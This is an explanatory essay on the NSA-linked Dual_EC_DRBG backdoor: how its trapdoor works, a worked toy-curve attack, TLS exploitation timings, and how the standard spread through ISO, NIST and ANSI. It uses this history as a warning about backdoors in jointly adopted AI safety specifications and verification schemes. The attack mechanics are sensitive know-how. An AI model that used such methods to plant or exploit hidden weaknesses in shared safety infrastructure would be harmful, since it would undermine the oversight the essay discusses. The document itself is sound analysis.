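# Dual_EC_DRBG and subverted cryptographic standards as a warning for jointly adopted AI safety specifications

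## Random number standards, trapdoors and shared AI specifications

Dual_EC_DRBG is an algorithm for generating random numbers. The National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence service, supplied it to standards bodies in the 2000s. It became both a US and an international standard, and companies built it into products that protect internet traffic. But whoever chose two of its constants could predict the numbers it produced. Cryptographers call this a backdoor, a hidden property that lets someone who knows of it defeat a design's protection.

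When several parties agree to rely on one technical design, whoever writes it may have an interest in making it weak. Some AI safety researchers now propose shared mathematical descriptions of the world and of acceptable behaviour in it, against which governments or companies would check powerful AI systems. If rival governments ever adopted such descriptions together, each would rely partly on mathematics contributed by its rivals. There is no public record of any governments doing this, and applying the history of cryptography to AI is reasoning by analogy.

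### Why encryption needs unpredictable numbers

Modern encryption methods, including AES, the most widely used cipher, are public. A message stays secret because only the sender and recipient know the key, which is a number. A key of 128 binary digits has about 3.4 × 10^38 possible values, far too many to try, but this protects the message only if the key could have been any of them. In 2008 the researcher Luciano Bello found that Debian, a version of the Linux operating system, had for more than a year and a half drawn its keys from fewer than 33,000 possibilities for each key type and size. The ciphers were sound, but an attacker could compute all the possible keys in advance.

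Computers follow instructions, so they can't easily produce unpredictable numbers on their own. They gather a little unpredictability from physical sources, such as electrical noise in a chip or the exact timing of keystrokes, and condense it into a short secret number called the seed. A random number generator, as the term is used here, is an algorithm that stretches the seed into a long stream of bits that look unpredictable. It keeps a secret internal state, which is initially derived from the seed. Each time a program asks for random bits, the generator uses one computation on the state to produce the output and another to produce a new state, which replaces the old one.

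The same seed always gives the same stream of numbers, so the generator is secure only if its state stays secret. Anyone who learns the state can compute every later number until the machine mixes in fresh noise. Some of the output is public, because internet protocols send certain random values in the open at the start of a connection, and the same generator may then produce the connection's secret key. A good generator makes it infeasible to work back from the public values to the state.

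Ordinary testing is little help in detecting a trapdoor. Laboratories test a generator's output for statistical flaws, such as too many zeros or repeating patterns. The output can pass all of these tests and still be fully predictable to someone who holds one extra piece of information.

### Elliptic curves and the discrete logarithm

In cryptography, an elliptic curve is a finite set of points, each a pair of large whole numbers that satisfy a fixed equation. A rule for adding two points always gives another point in the set. Adding d copies of a point Q with this rule gives a point P. Cryptographers call this point multiplication and write it P = dQ.

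Multiplying is quick even when d is enormous, because one can keep doubling. One addition gives two copies of Q, the next gives four, the next eight, so that a d with 256 binary digits takes about 255 doublings and at most as many further additions. Going the other way, from P and Q back to d, is the discrete logarithm problem. Nobody has published a comparable shortcut for well-chosen curves on ordinary computers. The best general methods need a number of steps close to the square root of the number of points, which for a curve of the usual size is again somewhere near 10^38. (A large enough quantum computer would solve the problem efficiently.)

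A trapdoor is a secret value that makes a computation easy for its holder while it stays infeasible for everyone else. Point multiplication offers a simple way to make one because it is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. A standard can include two points, P and Q, as constants that every user copies. If the designer picked both points at random, nobody knows the number d for which P = dQ, but a designer who picked Q and d first and multiplied them to get P knows d. Users can't tell from the points which method the designer used. Dual_EC_DRBG contains such a pair, and its d is the trapdoor.

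### How a US standard becomes a world standard

Most engineers rightly take their random number generators and constants from a standard, since amateurs who design their own get this wrong. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) writes the cryptographic standards for the U.S. federal government's unclassified systems, and the law requires it to consult the NSA. Its standards formally bind only federal agencies, but those agencies are a very large customer and buy cryptographic products that have passed testing against the standards. Manufacturers seldom build a separate version for everyone else, so an algorithm that NIST approves tends to ship worldwide.

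American standards can also spread abroad through a formal route. The American National Standards Institute (ANSI), a private body, accredits the committees that write voluntary standards for US industries, including banking. It also represents the US in the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) in Geneva, which has one member body per country. National delegations to ISO propose drafts, comment on them and vote. A draft that already has the backing of an American committee is well prepared by the time it reaches ISO, and once ISO adopts a standard, other countries often copy it into their national catalogues. World Trade Organization rules also encourage adoption by requiring governments to base technical regulations on international standards where suitable ones exist.

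All three bodies approved Dual_EC_DRBG. A vote for a long technical draft is some evidence that the delegates found it acceptable, but much weaker evidence that anybody checked where the constants came from.

### Guaranteed safe AI

Developers today mostly judge the safety of an AI system by trying it out. They run evaluations, and they hire people to provoke bad behaviour. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, object that such tests can reveal a failure but cannot show that none remains, and they want AI held to something closer to the standard for aircraft and nuclear plants. By their definition, a guaranteed safe AI system comes with a quantitative safety guarantee built from these components:

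| Component | What it is | Example: a self-driving car |
|---|---|---|
| World model | A mathematical description of how the system's actions affect its surroundings | Other road users and how they behave, the road layout, the weather |
| Safety specification | A mathematical statement of which effects are acceptable | Rules on lawful driving and on avoiding physical harm |
| Verifier | A procedure that establishes whether the system meets the specification, given the world model | A proof, or a proved upper limit on the probability of breaking the rules |

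In the strongest case, the verifier issues a proof certificate that a machine can check. Weaker guarantees also count, such as a risk estimate that converges on a reliable bound with more computation. Under the definition, the specification should express how much risk society will accept, which people ideally decide by "collective deliberation". The world model should cover every future effect of the system that bears on the specification, where feasible by overstating the range of possible outcomes.

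A proof that nobody comes to harm needs a world model, because harm happens out in the world. Without one, a proof can only relate a system's inputs to its outputs, for example by establishing that a program never prints a certain word.

The guarantee holds only relative to the world model. Suppose a verifier proves that the controller of a chemical plant never lets gas into an occupied room, but the model of the plant leaves out one valve. The proof would be correct for the model, but gas could still reach people in the real plant. Dalrymple and colleagues give a formula for the milder version of this problem. If the model is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each step, and the specification covers n steps, a flawless proof supports a probability of at least (1 − ε)^n that the system will meet the specification in reality. Over a thousand steps, this lower bound is about 37 percent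 if ε is one in a thousand, and about 90 percent if ε is one in ten thousand. The formula assumes that errors in the model are accidents with a known rate, so it would poorly describe a flaw that a contributor put there on purpose.

World models also vary in how fully people can inspect them. Dalrymple and colleagues rank them from no explicit model, through unreadable simulators learned from data, to causal models that human experts have fully audited, and finally to models proved to agree with the laws of physics. Engineers already write adequate models by hand for some aircraft controllers. Dalrymple and colleagues concede that this may be impossible for surroundings as complicated as the world economy, and that machine learning would have to do much of the modelling.

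Proofs are easier to trust than world models because a few hundred lines of code can check a proof without anyone having to understand it. No such program can check whether a world model matches the world. For this reason, in *Safeguarded AI*, the founding plan of a British research programme, Dalrymple (2024) wanted teams of people to audit the models. Ammann, the programme's current director, similarly writes in the plan's 2026 revision that as proof-writing scales up, "the trust base concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions". The numbers inside a world model are analogous to P and Q in Dual_EC_DRBG, since everyone downstream relies on them and nothing built on top of them can verify whether they were chosen honestly.

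Whether the approach can work for powerful general-purpose systems is disputed. A common objection is that the world is too complicated to model well enough. Dalrymple and colleagues answer that the proof can account for uncertainty in the model, and that every approach to safety rests on assumptions about the world, which a world model at least makes explicit. That seems right, but explicit assumptions can still be hard to check.

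### Why rival governments might share a model

A proof certificate convinces only those who accept the model behind it. If one government proves its AI system safe relative to a world model it wrote alone, a rival has little reason to be reassured. Ammann argues that, for organisations in general, the value of a proof depends on who is willing to act on it. With a shared world model and specification, each side could check the other's certificates by machine, perhaps without seeing the AI system itself, which neither would want to hand over.

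The best-developed proposal for building such models across borders comes from David Dalrymple, the software engineer who co-led the 2024 paper and who writes as davidad. He first sketched it in *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*, an early draft that his British programme later superseded. *Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment*, by Kolly and Segerie, gives a fuller account, which he proofread. AI systems would help translate scientific knowledge into one large formal model made of many parts, and people would verify it line by line. Software like the tools programmers use to track code changes would record every edit and each stakeholder's approval or objection. Dalrymple compared his proposed organisation to the International Space Station, with many companies and countries taking part in an overall programme, and he wanted an international consortium in place by 2029.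 *Roadmap for a collaborative prototype of an Open Agency*, a related plan he wrote with Turan, Collins and others, divides the modelling among technical communities in different fields.

On governance, however, davidad's answer, as Kolly and Segerie print it, was to collect "independent goal specifications and even differing world-models" from the stakeholders, rather than have them agree on a single world model. A formal bargaining procedure would then choose among the policies that cannot be improved for one party without making another worse off. This weakens the comparison with Dual_EC_DRBG, because a government that keeps its own world model is less exposed to a rival's constants. It would still have some exposure, since few governments could write every part of such a model alone, and a common library is meant to let them borrow parts.

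Dalrymple's 2024 plan gives a simple game-theoretic argument for why competitors would cooperate. At the time, he thought, people expected provable safety to take 30 years of research and to deliver 3 percent of the economic value of unconstrained AI in the meantime. In his model, those expectations make cooperation look undesirable to the players. If a successful programme changed them to 13 years and 6 percent, the players would face a stag hunt, in which cooperating is each player's best choice provided the others do the same. The figures are illustrative guesses. The plan's practical collaboration was also more modest than the theory, as it focused on countries whose citizens are exempt from a British security check on foreign researchers, which include the United States and Japan but not China.

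In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) approach shared specifications from the perspective of arms control. They suggest that countries could agree on behaviour specifications for their AI systems that are good for other countries, such as a rule that a model will not carry out a military first strike. Inspectors could gain confidence that a country had used the agreed specification by re-running part of the model's training. This is looser than Dalrymple's idea, because the specification guides training but no theorem proves that the trained model obeys it. Scher and Thiergart acknowledge the difficulty and estimate the time needed at "1–100? years", compared with 3 to 15 years for provably safe AI. The hypothetical rules in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) include similar norms, such as one that deployed models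 should promote respect for international agreements.

One risk of cooperation listed in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) is that a motivated party could do harm by "placing backdoors in jointly developed infrastructure".

### Where matters stand in late 2026

As of early December 2026, no rival governments are known to have jointly adopted a formal world model or safety specification for AI. So far, governments have talked to each other, scientists have agreed about research, and a British programme has turned towards other goals.

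Talks between the United States and China on AI safety have become more regular. The two countries agreed at a summit in Beijing in May 2026 to start a new round of discussions, according to *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026). The former officials in Chow's article favour the talks partly because they would show Washington China's advances and vulnerabilities, so the parties to a safety dialogue may have aims other than safety. In September the two governments announced a standing dialogue, due to meet by November, as reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), on the site ChinaTechNews, quotes both official texts. They provide for an exchange of views on risks and benefits and a channel to communicate about incidents, which is far short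 of a common mathematical model. The White House text calls the subject "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred term, while the Chinese text calls it AI. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 11 November that the dialogue had begun.

Scientists have gone further, though on an easier question. Singapore hosted its second International Scientific Exchange on AI Safety in May 2026, and more than 100 contributors from 13 countries helped produce a list of research priorities. They included people from Tsinghua University, Shanghai AI Lab, Huawei, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The list includes work on specifying what an AI system should do and verifying that it does it. The contributors presented the list as a scientific consensus on research and expressly not as policy, so it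 doesn't commit any government to anything.

The British programme was the most direct attempt to put Dalrymple's idea into practice. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public funder of high-risk research, runs it with a budget of £59 million, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page. The programme originally aimed to demonstrate a "gatekeeper", an AI system that lets another AI act only within agreed specifications, and to build a consensus that powerful AI should operate only in this way. In November 2025 ARIA cancelled the part of the programme that would have trained specialised AI systems for this purpose. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that frontier models had improved faster than he expected and would probably acquire the needed skills anyway. He has since become the programme's technical adviser, with Nora Ammann as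 director.

Ammann's revised plan of May 2026 moves £18 million from the cancelled work to software tools for modelling and proof, and makes cybersecurity the first application. It also gives a political reason for the change: "timely international consensus on a gatekeeper workflow has become less likely". The programme runs until the end of 2027. One challenge the plan describes as open is how to transfer a proof between organisations so that a party that took no part in the verification has good reason to believe the proof is about the system in front of them.

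## How Dual_EC_DRBG works and how its trapdoor opens it

Dual_EC_DRBG stands for Dual Elliptic Curve Deterministic Random Bit Generator, and "dual" refers to the two points, P and Q, that every copy of the algorithm contains. Most generators scramble their state with a cipher or a hash function, a fixed procedure that turns any input into a scrambled number of set length. Dual_EC_DRBG uses point multiplication instead, which makes it about a hundred times slower than the alternatives but allowed NIST to present it as the only generator in its standard linked to a hard problem in number theory.

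### From state to output

The steps below follow NIST's *SP 800-90* (2007), the revised US standard. The smallest of its three versions uses an elliptic curve named P-256, on which each coordinate of a point is a number of 256 bits. Let x(A) stand for the x-coordinate of a point A. Starting from a secret seed s0, the generator computes:

- the new state, s1 = x(s0·P)
- the first output, r1 = x(s1·Q), without its top 16 bits
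- the next state, s2 = x(s1·P)
- the second output, r2 = x(s2·Q), again without its top 16 bits

It carries on in the same way for as long as a program wants more. Each output has 240 bits, or 30 bytes.

NIST wrote in the standard that an adversary who knows r1 can't determine s1 without solving the discrete logarithm problem. As far as anyone knows, that is true even of an adversary who holds the trapdoor. But the trapdoor lets an attacker compute s2 without learning s1, and every later output follows from s2.

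### The Shumow-Ferguson attack

Shumow and Ferguson, both researchers at Microsoft, presented the attack in a short conference talk in 2007, *On the Possibility of a Back Door in the NIST SP800-90...*

Suppose an attacker knows the number d for which P = dQ, and suppose for the moment that the generator doesn't drop any bits. The output r1 is then the x-coordinate of the point R = s1·Q. The attacker puts r1 into the equation of the curve, solves it for y, and so has the whole point R. Multiplying R by d gives

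d·R = d·(s1·Q) = s1·(d·Q) = s1·P

because the order of the multiplications makes no difference. The x-coordinate of s1·P is s2, the generator's next state. From there the attacker runs the algorithm exactly as the victim's computer does, and gets the same numbers.

The equation gives two values of y, so there are two candidates for R, which are mirror images of each other. Multiplying each by d gives another pair of mirror images, which share an x-coordinate, so either candidate works.

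Dropping 16 bits makes more work for the attacker, because there are 2^16, or 65,536, ways to fill them in. About half of the resulting numbers are not the x-coordinate of any point on the curve, which leaves about 2^15 candidates. The attacker multiplies the point for each candidate by d, computes the output that would come next, and discards the candidate if the victim's next output is different. Shumow and Ferguson tried this with a Q they had made themselves. In every run, 32 bytes of output (one full block and two bytes of the next) were enough to identify the state.

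A computer can do all this in seconds. Adamantiadis published a working program in a blog post, *Dual_Ec_Drbg backdoor*. In *On the Practical Exploitability of Dual EC in TLS Implementations*, Checkoway, Fredrikson and colleagues (2014) timed that program at about 18.5 seconds on one processor core, while their own code took 3.7 seconds.

Making the trapdoor is even easier than using it, and a designer can do it even if P is already fixed. *The basic back door* (2014), a page on a research site about the algorithm, describes the method for that case. The designer picks a secret number e, publishes Q = e·P, and computes d as the inverse of e, so that d times e leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by the number of points on the curve.

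Shumow and Ferguson wrote that they were not accusing NIST of planting a backdoor and did not know whether the generator's designer (the NSA) knew d. They argued that the generator's unpredictability depends on a single instance of the discrete logarithm problem, the one that links P and Q. The same d applies to every user of the standard points, so anyone who learns it can attack them all, whereas a stolen secret key normally exposes only one user. As repairs, they suggested dropping about half of the bits of each output, which would leave an attacker with around 2^127 candidates on P-256, or generating a fresh random Q for each copy of the generator.

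### A worked example on a tiny curve

The attack is short enough to do by hand on the curve y² = x³ + 2x + 2 modulo 17. "Modulo 17" means that only the remainder after division by 17 counts, so 20 and 3 are the same number. The curve has 19 points, if one includes a special point that plays the part of zero, and 19 copies of any point add up to zero. Take Q = (5,1). Its first nine multiples are:

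| Multiple | Point | Multiple | Point | Multiple | Point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1·Q | (5,1) | 4·Q | (3,1) | 7·Q | (0,6) |
| 2·Q | (6,3) | 5·Q | (9,16) | 8·Q | (13,7) |
| 3·Q | (10,6) | 6·Q | (16,13) | 9·Q | (7,6) |

The other multiples are mirror images of these. For example, 18·Q has the same x-coordinate as 1·Q, and 15·Q the same as 4·Q.

The designer secretly picks d = 3 and publishes P = 3·Q = (10,6). A user starts the generator from the seed s0 = 7. To keep the arithmetic short, this version doesn't drop any bits. Since P is 3·Q, the point 7·P is 21·Q, which is the same as 2·Q, so the first state is 6. The rest follows in the same way:

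| Step | State | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | x(7·P) = 6 | x(6·Q) = 16 |
| 2 | x(6·P) = 5 | x(5·Q) = 9 |
| 3 | x(5·P) = 3 | x(3·Q) = 10 |

The attacker sees only the first output, 16. Substituting x = 16 into the curve's equation gives y² = 16 modulo 17, so the point is (16,4) or (16,13). Because d is 3, the attacker triples the point, which gives (5,1) or (5,16) respectively. Either way the x-coordinate is 5, which is the generator's second state. The attacker can then compute the second output, x(5·Q) = 9, the third state, x(5·P) = 3, and the third and last output, x(3·Q) = 10, without knowing the seed or the first state.

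On a curve this small, anyone could find d by trying every possibility, which is infeasible on P-256.

### Extra input and the 2007 revision

The standard lets a program mix extra input, such as the current time, into the state whenever it requests random numbers. In the first version, from June 2006, this often blocked the attack. Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen (2015) explain why in *Dual EC*.

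The generator first hashes the extra input into a number h. It then combines h with the current state s1 to get t = s1 XOR h, where XOR compares two binary numbers bit by bit and writes a 1 wherever they differ. The next state is x(t·P). The attacker can still compute s1·P from the output r1, but can no longer use it to find the next state, even if they know h.

If t were s1 + h, the attacker could compute h·P and add it to s1·P to get t·P. But t is s1 XOR h, and XOR only sometimes gives the same result as addition. For example, 4 XOR 3 is 7, the same as 4 + 3, but 6 XOR 3 is 5, while 6 + 3 is 9. The difference between t and s1 depends on the secret bits of s1 in the positions where h has a 1. A typical h has about 128 such positions, so the attacker would face roughly 2^128 possibilities.

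The exception was a request for more than 30 bytes. The generator mixes in extra input only once per request, at the start, so the attacker could use one block of the reply to work out the state behind the next block.

In March 2007 NIST revised the standard and added one line, an extra update of the state at the end of every request.

| | June 2006 | March 2007 |
|---|---|---|
| Output | r1 = x(s1·Q) | r1 = x(s1·Q) |
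| Update at the end of the request | None | s2 = x(s1·P) |
| Extra input for the next request | t = s1 XOR h | t = s2 XOR h |
| State behind the next output | x(t·P) | x(t·P) |
| What d gives the attacker | s1·P, but not t | s2, and so t for anyone who can guess h |

The attacker can now compute s2 from r1 as before, apply the XOR to a known number, and continue. Extra input that is hard to guess stops the attack in both versions.

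Elaine Barker of NIST announced the revision by email on 12 March 2007. She described the step as "inadvertently omitted" from the specification and needed for "backtracking resistance", according to the copy forwarded to a cryptography mailing list in *Revisions to NIST Special Publications* (Bellovin, 2007). A generator has this property if someone who copies its current state can't work out the numbers it produced earlier. The 2006 version did have a small gap here, because it still held s1 in memory after producing r1. Anyone who stole s1 could recompute r1, though no earlier output.

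The official reason therefore describes a real defect, but the new line may not have been a sensible remedy. Bernstein, Checkoway, Green and Lange examined the change in 2014, after Lange noticed it that January, almost seven years after NIST made it. They point out in *Modification in SP800-90 in March 2007* that NIST could have had the generator produce its output first and update the state afterwards, which would have fixed the defect with less computation and kept the attack blocked. Their theory is that the NSA's original design had no extra input, that NIST added it to match the other generators in the standard, and that the NSA then noticed that the input blocked the attack and persuaded NIST to make the change. The algebra proves the effect of the new line, but they write that its purpose is unclear.

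### Breaking real encrypted connections

An attacker who knows d still needs to see enough consecutive output, and a program may not reveal that much. Checkoway and colleagues therefore tested the attack on TLS, the protocol that encrypts most web traffic. At the start of a TLS connection, the server sends a 28-byte random value unencrypted, usually along with a session identifier of up to 32 bytes that may also be random. It also generates a secret number, which it uses to agree on an encryption key with the visitor. If all of these come from Dual_EC_DRBG, the attacker may be able to compute the secret number from the public values.

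The researchers studied four TLS libraries, which other software uses for encryption: the C and Java versions of RSA Security's BSAFE, Microsoft's SChannel, and the open-source OpenSSL. They did not know d for the standard points, so they made a new Q from a secret number they chose and put it into each library. For the three closed-source libraries, they had to take apart the compiled code, replace the points and the tables of precomputed multiples, and bypass checks against tampering.

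They then recorded connections and attacked the recordings, as an eavesdropper would. From the public values they recovered the generator's state, and from the state they computed the server's secret number. To confirm it, they derived the matching public key and compared it with the one the server had sent. They succeeded against all four libraries, after repairing a bug in OpenSSL. These were the worst-case times on a cluster of 16 processors:

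| Library and situation | Consecutive bytes available | Worst-case time |
|---|---|---|
| BSAFE for C | 31 to 60 | 0.04 minutes |
| BSAFE for Java | 28 | 64 minutes |
| SChannel, using earlier connections | 28 | 63 minutes |
| SChannel, using one connection | About 30, partly altered | 183 minutes |
| Repaired OpenSSL, with most of the extra input known | 32 | 0.02 minutes |
| Repaired OpenSSL, with 35 bits of it unknown | 32 | 83 minutes |

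The differences come from programming choices that look harmless. A quirk in how BSAFE for C saves leftover bytes means that the session identifier and the random value together always contain one complete 30-byte block. Breaking a connection took a few seconds on the cluster and, according to the summary by Checkoway and colleagues, less than a minute on an old laptop. BSAFE for Java reveals only 28 bytes in a row, so the attacker has to guess 32 missing bits instead of 16. SChannel alters the first four bytes of its session identifier before sending it, which raises the number of candidates to about 2^34 and the time to about three hours.

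In OpenSSL, a bug shut the generator down as soon as it started. This version of the library had still passed federal validation, because the bug didn't appear in the mode used for testing. OpenSSL was the only one of the four to use extra input, made up of the time, a counter and a process number. Each further bit of this input that the attacker doesn't know doubles the time the attack takes.

None of these times is much of an obstacle for a government. The work splits into independent pieces, and Bernstein and colleagues estimate that about 1,000 processors would finish most of the attacks within a minute. An eavesdropper can also record connections now and decrypt them years later. If the server uses certain common types of digital signature, breaking a single connection also reveals the server's long-term signing key, which lets the attacker impersonate the server.

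Richard George, technical director of the NSA's defensive branch until 2011, told a conference in May 2014 that he had challenged critics to generate their own parameters and recover data in real life, and that "No one has done it yet". Checkoway and colleagues had reported doing this in the paper they posted the month before.

The experiments prove what someone holding d could do, but not whether anyone holds the d for the standard points. They also don't show that most web traffic was exposed. A scan of 8 million servers found only 386 with the recognisable string that BSAFE for Java adds to its connections, although BSAFE for C adds no such string and could be more common. The 2007 revision made no difference to these particular attacks, because three of the libraries don't use extra input and OpenSSL's 32-byte session identifier is just long enough to get around the problem in the 2006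 version.

Checkoway and colleagues conclude from this variation that someone who plants a flawed generator would do well to influence the software around it too. They found a possible example in Extended Random, a proposed extension to TLS that the US Department of Defense had requested. It makes servers send many more random bytes unencrypted, which could make the attack up to 65,000 times faster. BSAFE for Java contained code for the extension, but it was switched off, and the researchers had no evidence that RSA ever shipped a version with it switched on.

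### The security proofs and what they assumed

Dual_EC_DRBG had a mathematical proof of security before NIST published the standard. Brown (2006), in *Conjectured Security of the ANSI-NIST Elliptic Curve RNG*, proved in March of that year that the generator is secure if three conjectures are true. A fuller version followed from Brown and Gjøsteen (2007), in *A Security Analysis of the NIST SP 800-90 Elliptic Curve Random Number Generator*. Here "secure" means that no feasible computation can tell the output from truly random bits. Each conjecture asserts that a certain problem is hard:

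- **Decisional Diffie-Hellman problem:** given P, a·P and b·P for secret random numbers a and b, tell the point ab·P from a random point. Cryptographers widely believe that this is infeasible on curves like P-256.
- **x-logarithm problem:** given a multiple of P, tell whether the multiplier was any random number or the x-coordinate of a point on the curve. The proof needs this because the generator's states are always x-coordinates.
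- **Truncated point problem:** tell an x-coordinate with its top bits missing from a random string of bits.

In the central step of the proof, Q equals q·P for some number q. If the current state is s, the output comes from the point s·Q. The points Q, s·P and s·Q are therefore q·P, s·P and qs·P, which is the pattern in the Diffie-Hellman problem. If that problem is hard, s·Q looks like a random point, even to someone who also sees s·P. Under the x-logarithm conjecture, the next state can then be treated as a fresh random number, so the same argument applies to each later output.

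All of this requires that the adversary doesn't know q. Someone who does can multiply s·P by q and check whether the answer is s·Q. Since q is the inverse of d, anyone who knows one can compute the other. The theorem avoids this problem by assuming that Q is a random point whose relation to P the adversary doesn't know. The proof is valid under that assumption, but it doesn't apply to a designer who computed Q from P and kept q.

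Brown and Gjøsteen knew this. They note that their proof "makes essential use of Q being random", since otherwise an adversary might know a d with dQ = P and recover the state from the output. They recommend choosing Q in a way that others can verify, for instance by deriving it from a hash function. The assumption appears in a remark after the main theorem, but the abstract mentions only the three conjectures. A busy engineer could reasonably have taken the abstract to mean that the generator was safe if the conjectures were true. Proving them, however, would not show whether anybody knew d, because that depended on how P and Q had been chosen.

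If a dishonest designer picks q at random and keeps it secret, Q is still a random point to everyone else, so the theorem still applies to them. The proof therefore gives the designer an argument that rivals can't exploit the backdoor.

One of the three conjectures failed. Brown and Gjøsteen calculated that dropping only 16 bits leaves each block of output slightly uneven, giving the best possible test an advantage of about 1 in 641 over guessing. Other cryptographers had found the same bias in 2006. Brown and Gjøsteen argued that it is harmless when the output serves as keys, and they suggested dropping more bits where the bias mattered.

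### Why statistical tests could not find the trapdoor

The bias comes from dropping too few bits, not from the trapdoor, and it would be just as large if the designer had chosen P and Q honestly.

The number of points on P-256 is prime, so for any two nonzero points P and Q there is some d such that P = dQ, even if nobody knows it. A pair of points made from a random secret d is as random as a pair picked honestly, and with the same points and seed the generator produces the same bits in both cases. No statistical test of those bits can distinguish the two cases, however many bits it examines, because the only difference is whether the designer knows d.

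This is not specific to elliptic curves. Dodis, Ganesh and colleagues (2016) proved in *A Formal Treatment of Backdoored Pseudorandom Generators* that generators with a trapdoor are equivalent to a form of public-key encryption whose locked messages look like random bits. Anyone can lock a message, but only the holder of a private key can unlock it. Dual_EC_DRBG's output is in effect a locked message containing the generator's next state, and d is the private key. A test that could detect the trapdoor from the output could also tell locked messages from random bits, which would break the encryption. The equivalence also makes it possible to build generators with a trapdoor but without Dual_EC_DRBG's bias.

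In official product testing under the standard, laboratories feed a generator known inputs and check that it gives the expected results. This catches programming mistakes, though it did not catch the one in OpenSSL. If a product that used the standard points passed, the manufacturer had copied P and Q correctly, along with any relation between them that the designer had built in.

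## How Dual_EC_DRBG was adopted and why it lasted

The standards committees, not the testing laboratories, were responsible for asking where P and Q came from. ISO approved the generator in 2005, NIST in 2006 and ANSI in 2007. By 2005, members of the ANSI committee already knew that whoever chose the points might hold a trapdoor. The approval process is fairly well documented because NIST later released many of its records and its staff spoke openly about their mistakes.

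### A banking committee and an intelligence agency

The work began in 1998 in X9, the committee that ANSI accredits to write standards for the US financial industry. X9's project on random numbers, X9.82, made little progress until 2003, when John Kelsey, a cryptographer at NIST, joined. In his December 2013 slides, *800-90 and Dual EC DRBG*, Kelsey recalled that the project became mainly a US government effort by NIST and the NSA, with some participation from CSE, Canada's signals intelligence agency.

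According to Kelsey (2015), in *Dual EC DRBG and NIST Crypto Process Review*, the NSA supplied Dual_EC_DRBG and a generator built on a hash function, and NIST then extensively reworked the hash-based one. NIST supplied the other two designs. The fullest official account of what followed is *NIST Cryptographic Standards and Guidelines Development Process* (2014), a review by the NIST Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology that includes individual reports by seven outside experts. NIST staff told the experts that they had concentrated on the generators made from ciphers and hash functions, which they understood. One of the experts, the Princeton computer scientist Edward Felten, wrote that NIST had no elliptic curve expert at the time.

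In an internal draft that Bernstein and colleagues reprint, Kelsey wrote that the section on generators based on number theory reached the limit of his competence, and he asked for "one of the NSA guys" with the right background to look it over. A page later, he drafted a paragraph suggesting Dual_EC_DRBG to very conservative designers and added, "I'm really blowing smoke here."

Readers could not see any of this in the finished NIST standard, which lists Kelsey and his colleague Elaine Barker as its two authors. Bernstein and colleagues know of no document published at the time that identifies the NSA as the generator's source. Kelsey eventually said publicly that P and Q came "ultimately from designers of Dual EC DRBG at NSA", as quoted in Project Bullrun's *Where does Dual EC come from?* (2014).

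### How the generator reached ISO

ISO had its own project on random number generation, and by the summer of 2003 one of its subcommittees had a draft standard that did not contain Dual_EC_DRBG. National bodies sent in more than 150 comments, most of them small corrections. Of the 24 countries that voted, 19 approved the draft.

The United States was the only country to object to the whole document. In a comment that Bernstein and colleagues obtained, it called the draft "lacking sufficient depth in many areas" and proposed that ISO start again from X9.82, which it described as much further developed. It acknowledged that X9.82 was not yet an approved standard and needed more work. It attached a 153-page replacement in ISO's format, which contained a full description of Dual_EC_DRBG with the same P and Q that NIST later standardised.

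The ISO delegates dropped a draft that most of them had approved and accepted the American replacement. ISO published it in 2005, before either of the American bodies had approved it.

This route kept the generator away from the people most likely to find fault with it. Kostyuk and Landau (2022), in *Dueling over Dual_EC_DRBG*, point out that academic cryptographers do much of the checking of NIST's proposals but are scarce at ANSI, where membership is expensive, and nearly absent from ISO, which admits only national standards bodies. Both organisations also charge for their documents. NIST needed ANSI's special permission to post the X9 draft for a public workshop in July 2004, and removed it afterwards. Kostyuk and Landau regard the order of events as a clever move by the NSA. It may have been, but the order alone is weak evidence of a plan, because NIST often built on work done elsewhere,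 as they also note, and X9 had started its project years earlier.

### The emails of October 2004

At that workshop Don Johnson, of the security company Entrust, presented the generator and argued that its "increased assurance" justified its slowness. On 27 October 2004 Kelsey asked him, in an email with the subject "Minding our Ps and Qs in Dual_EC", whether he knew where Q came from.

Johnson answered 25 minutes later. He wrote that P was the usual base point of the curve and Q was "(in essence) the public key for some random private key." He added that Q could instead have been generated the way such base points are, but the NSA had "kyboshed" that idea and he was "not allowed to publicly discuss it". Kelsey forwarded the reply to a colleague within half an hour. Ten years later, when the emails became public, Kelsey wrote that he "didn't catch why this was significant then".

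Anyone who holds that private key can compute the trapdoor from it, so Johnson had described how a trapdoor is created, apparently without noticing. The idea the NSA rejected would have generated Q without anyone knowing the key.

The email is good evidence of what the NSA did, though it comes from only one participant and doesn't include the NSA's reason. Bernstein and colleagues find it hard to imagine a legitimate reason for silencing Johnson. The Department of Defense was already using the generator with the old Q, which gave the NSA a possible reason to refuse a new one, but that would not explain why Johnson couldn't talk about the alternative.

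### Certicom's patent application

Within three months, two other members of the X9 group had worked out the whole attack. Daniel Brown and Scott Vanstone, of the Canadian company Certicom, filed a provisional patent application in January 2005. They wrote that people who standardise or implement the algorithm might have information that reveals all its future output, and that web encryption would make the attack convenient. Brown published the generator's security proof the following year.

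Certicom tried to patent the deliberate use of the trapdoor for "key escrow", in which a trusted party such as a law enforcement agency can recover users' keys. It also tried to patent ways to prevent the trapdoor, including choosing the points by hashing a published seed.

The US patent office sends applications that might affect national security to the defence agencies, which can ask for secrecy. It referred this one to the Department of Defense in the spring of 2005, and the department recommended against secrecy in February 2006. Bernstein and colleagues conclude that the NSA, which is part of the department, knew of the trapdoor by April 2005 at the latest. The international application, which clearly describes the attack, appeared online in July 2006, a month after NIST issued its standard. Hardly anyone read it until December 2013, when Tanja Lange described it at a conference in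 Germany.

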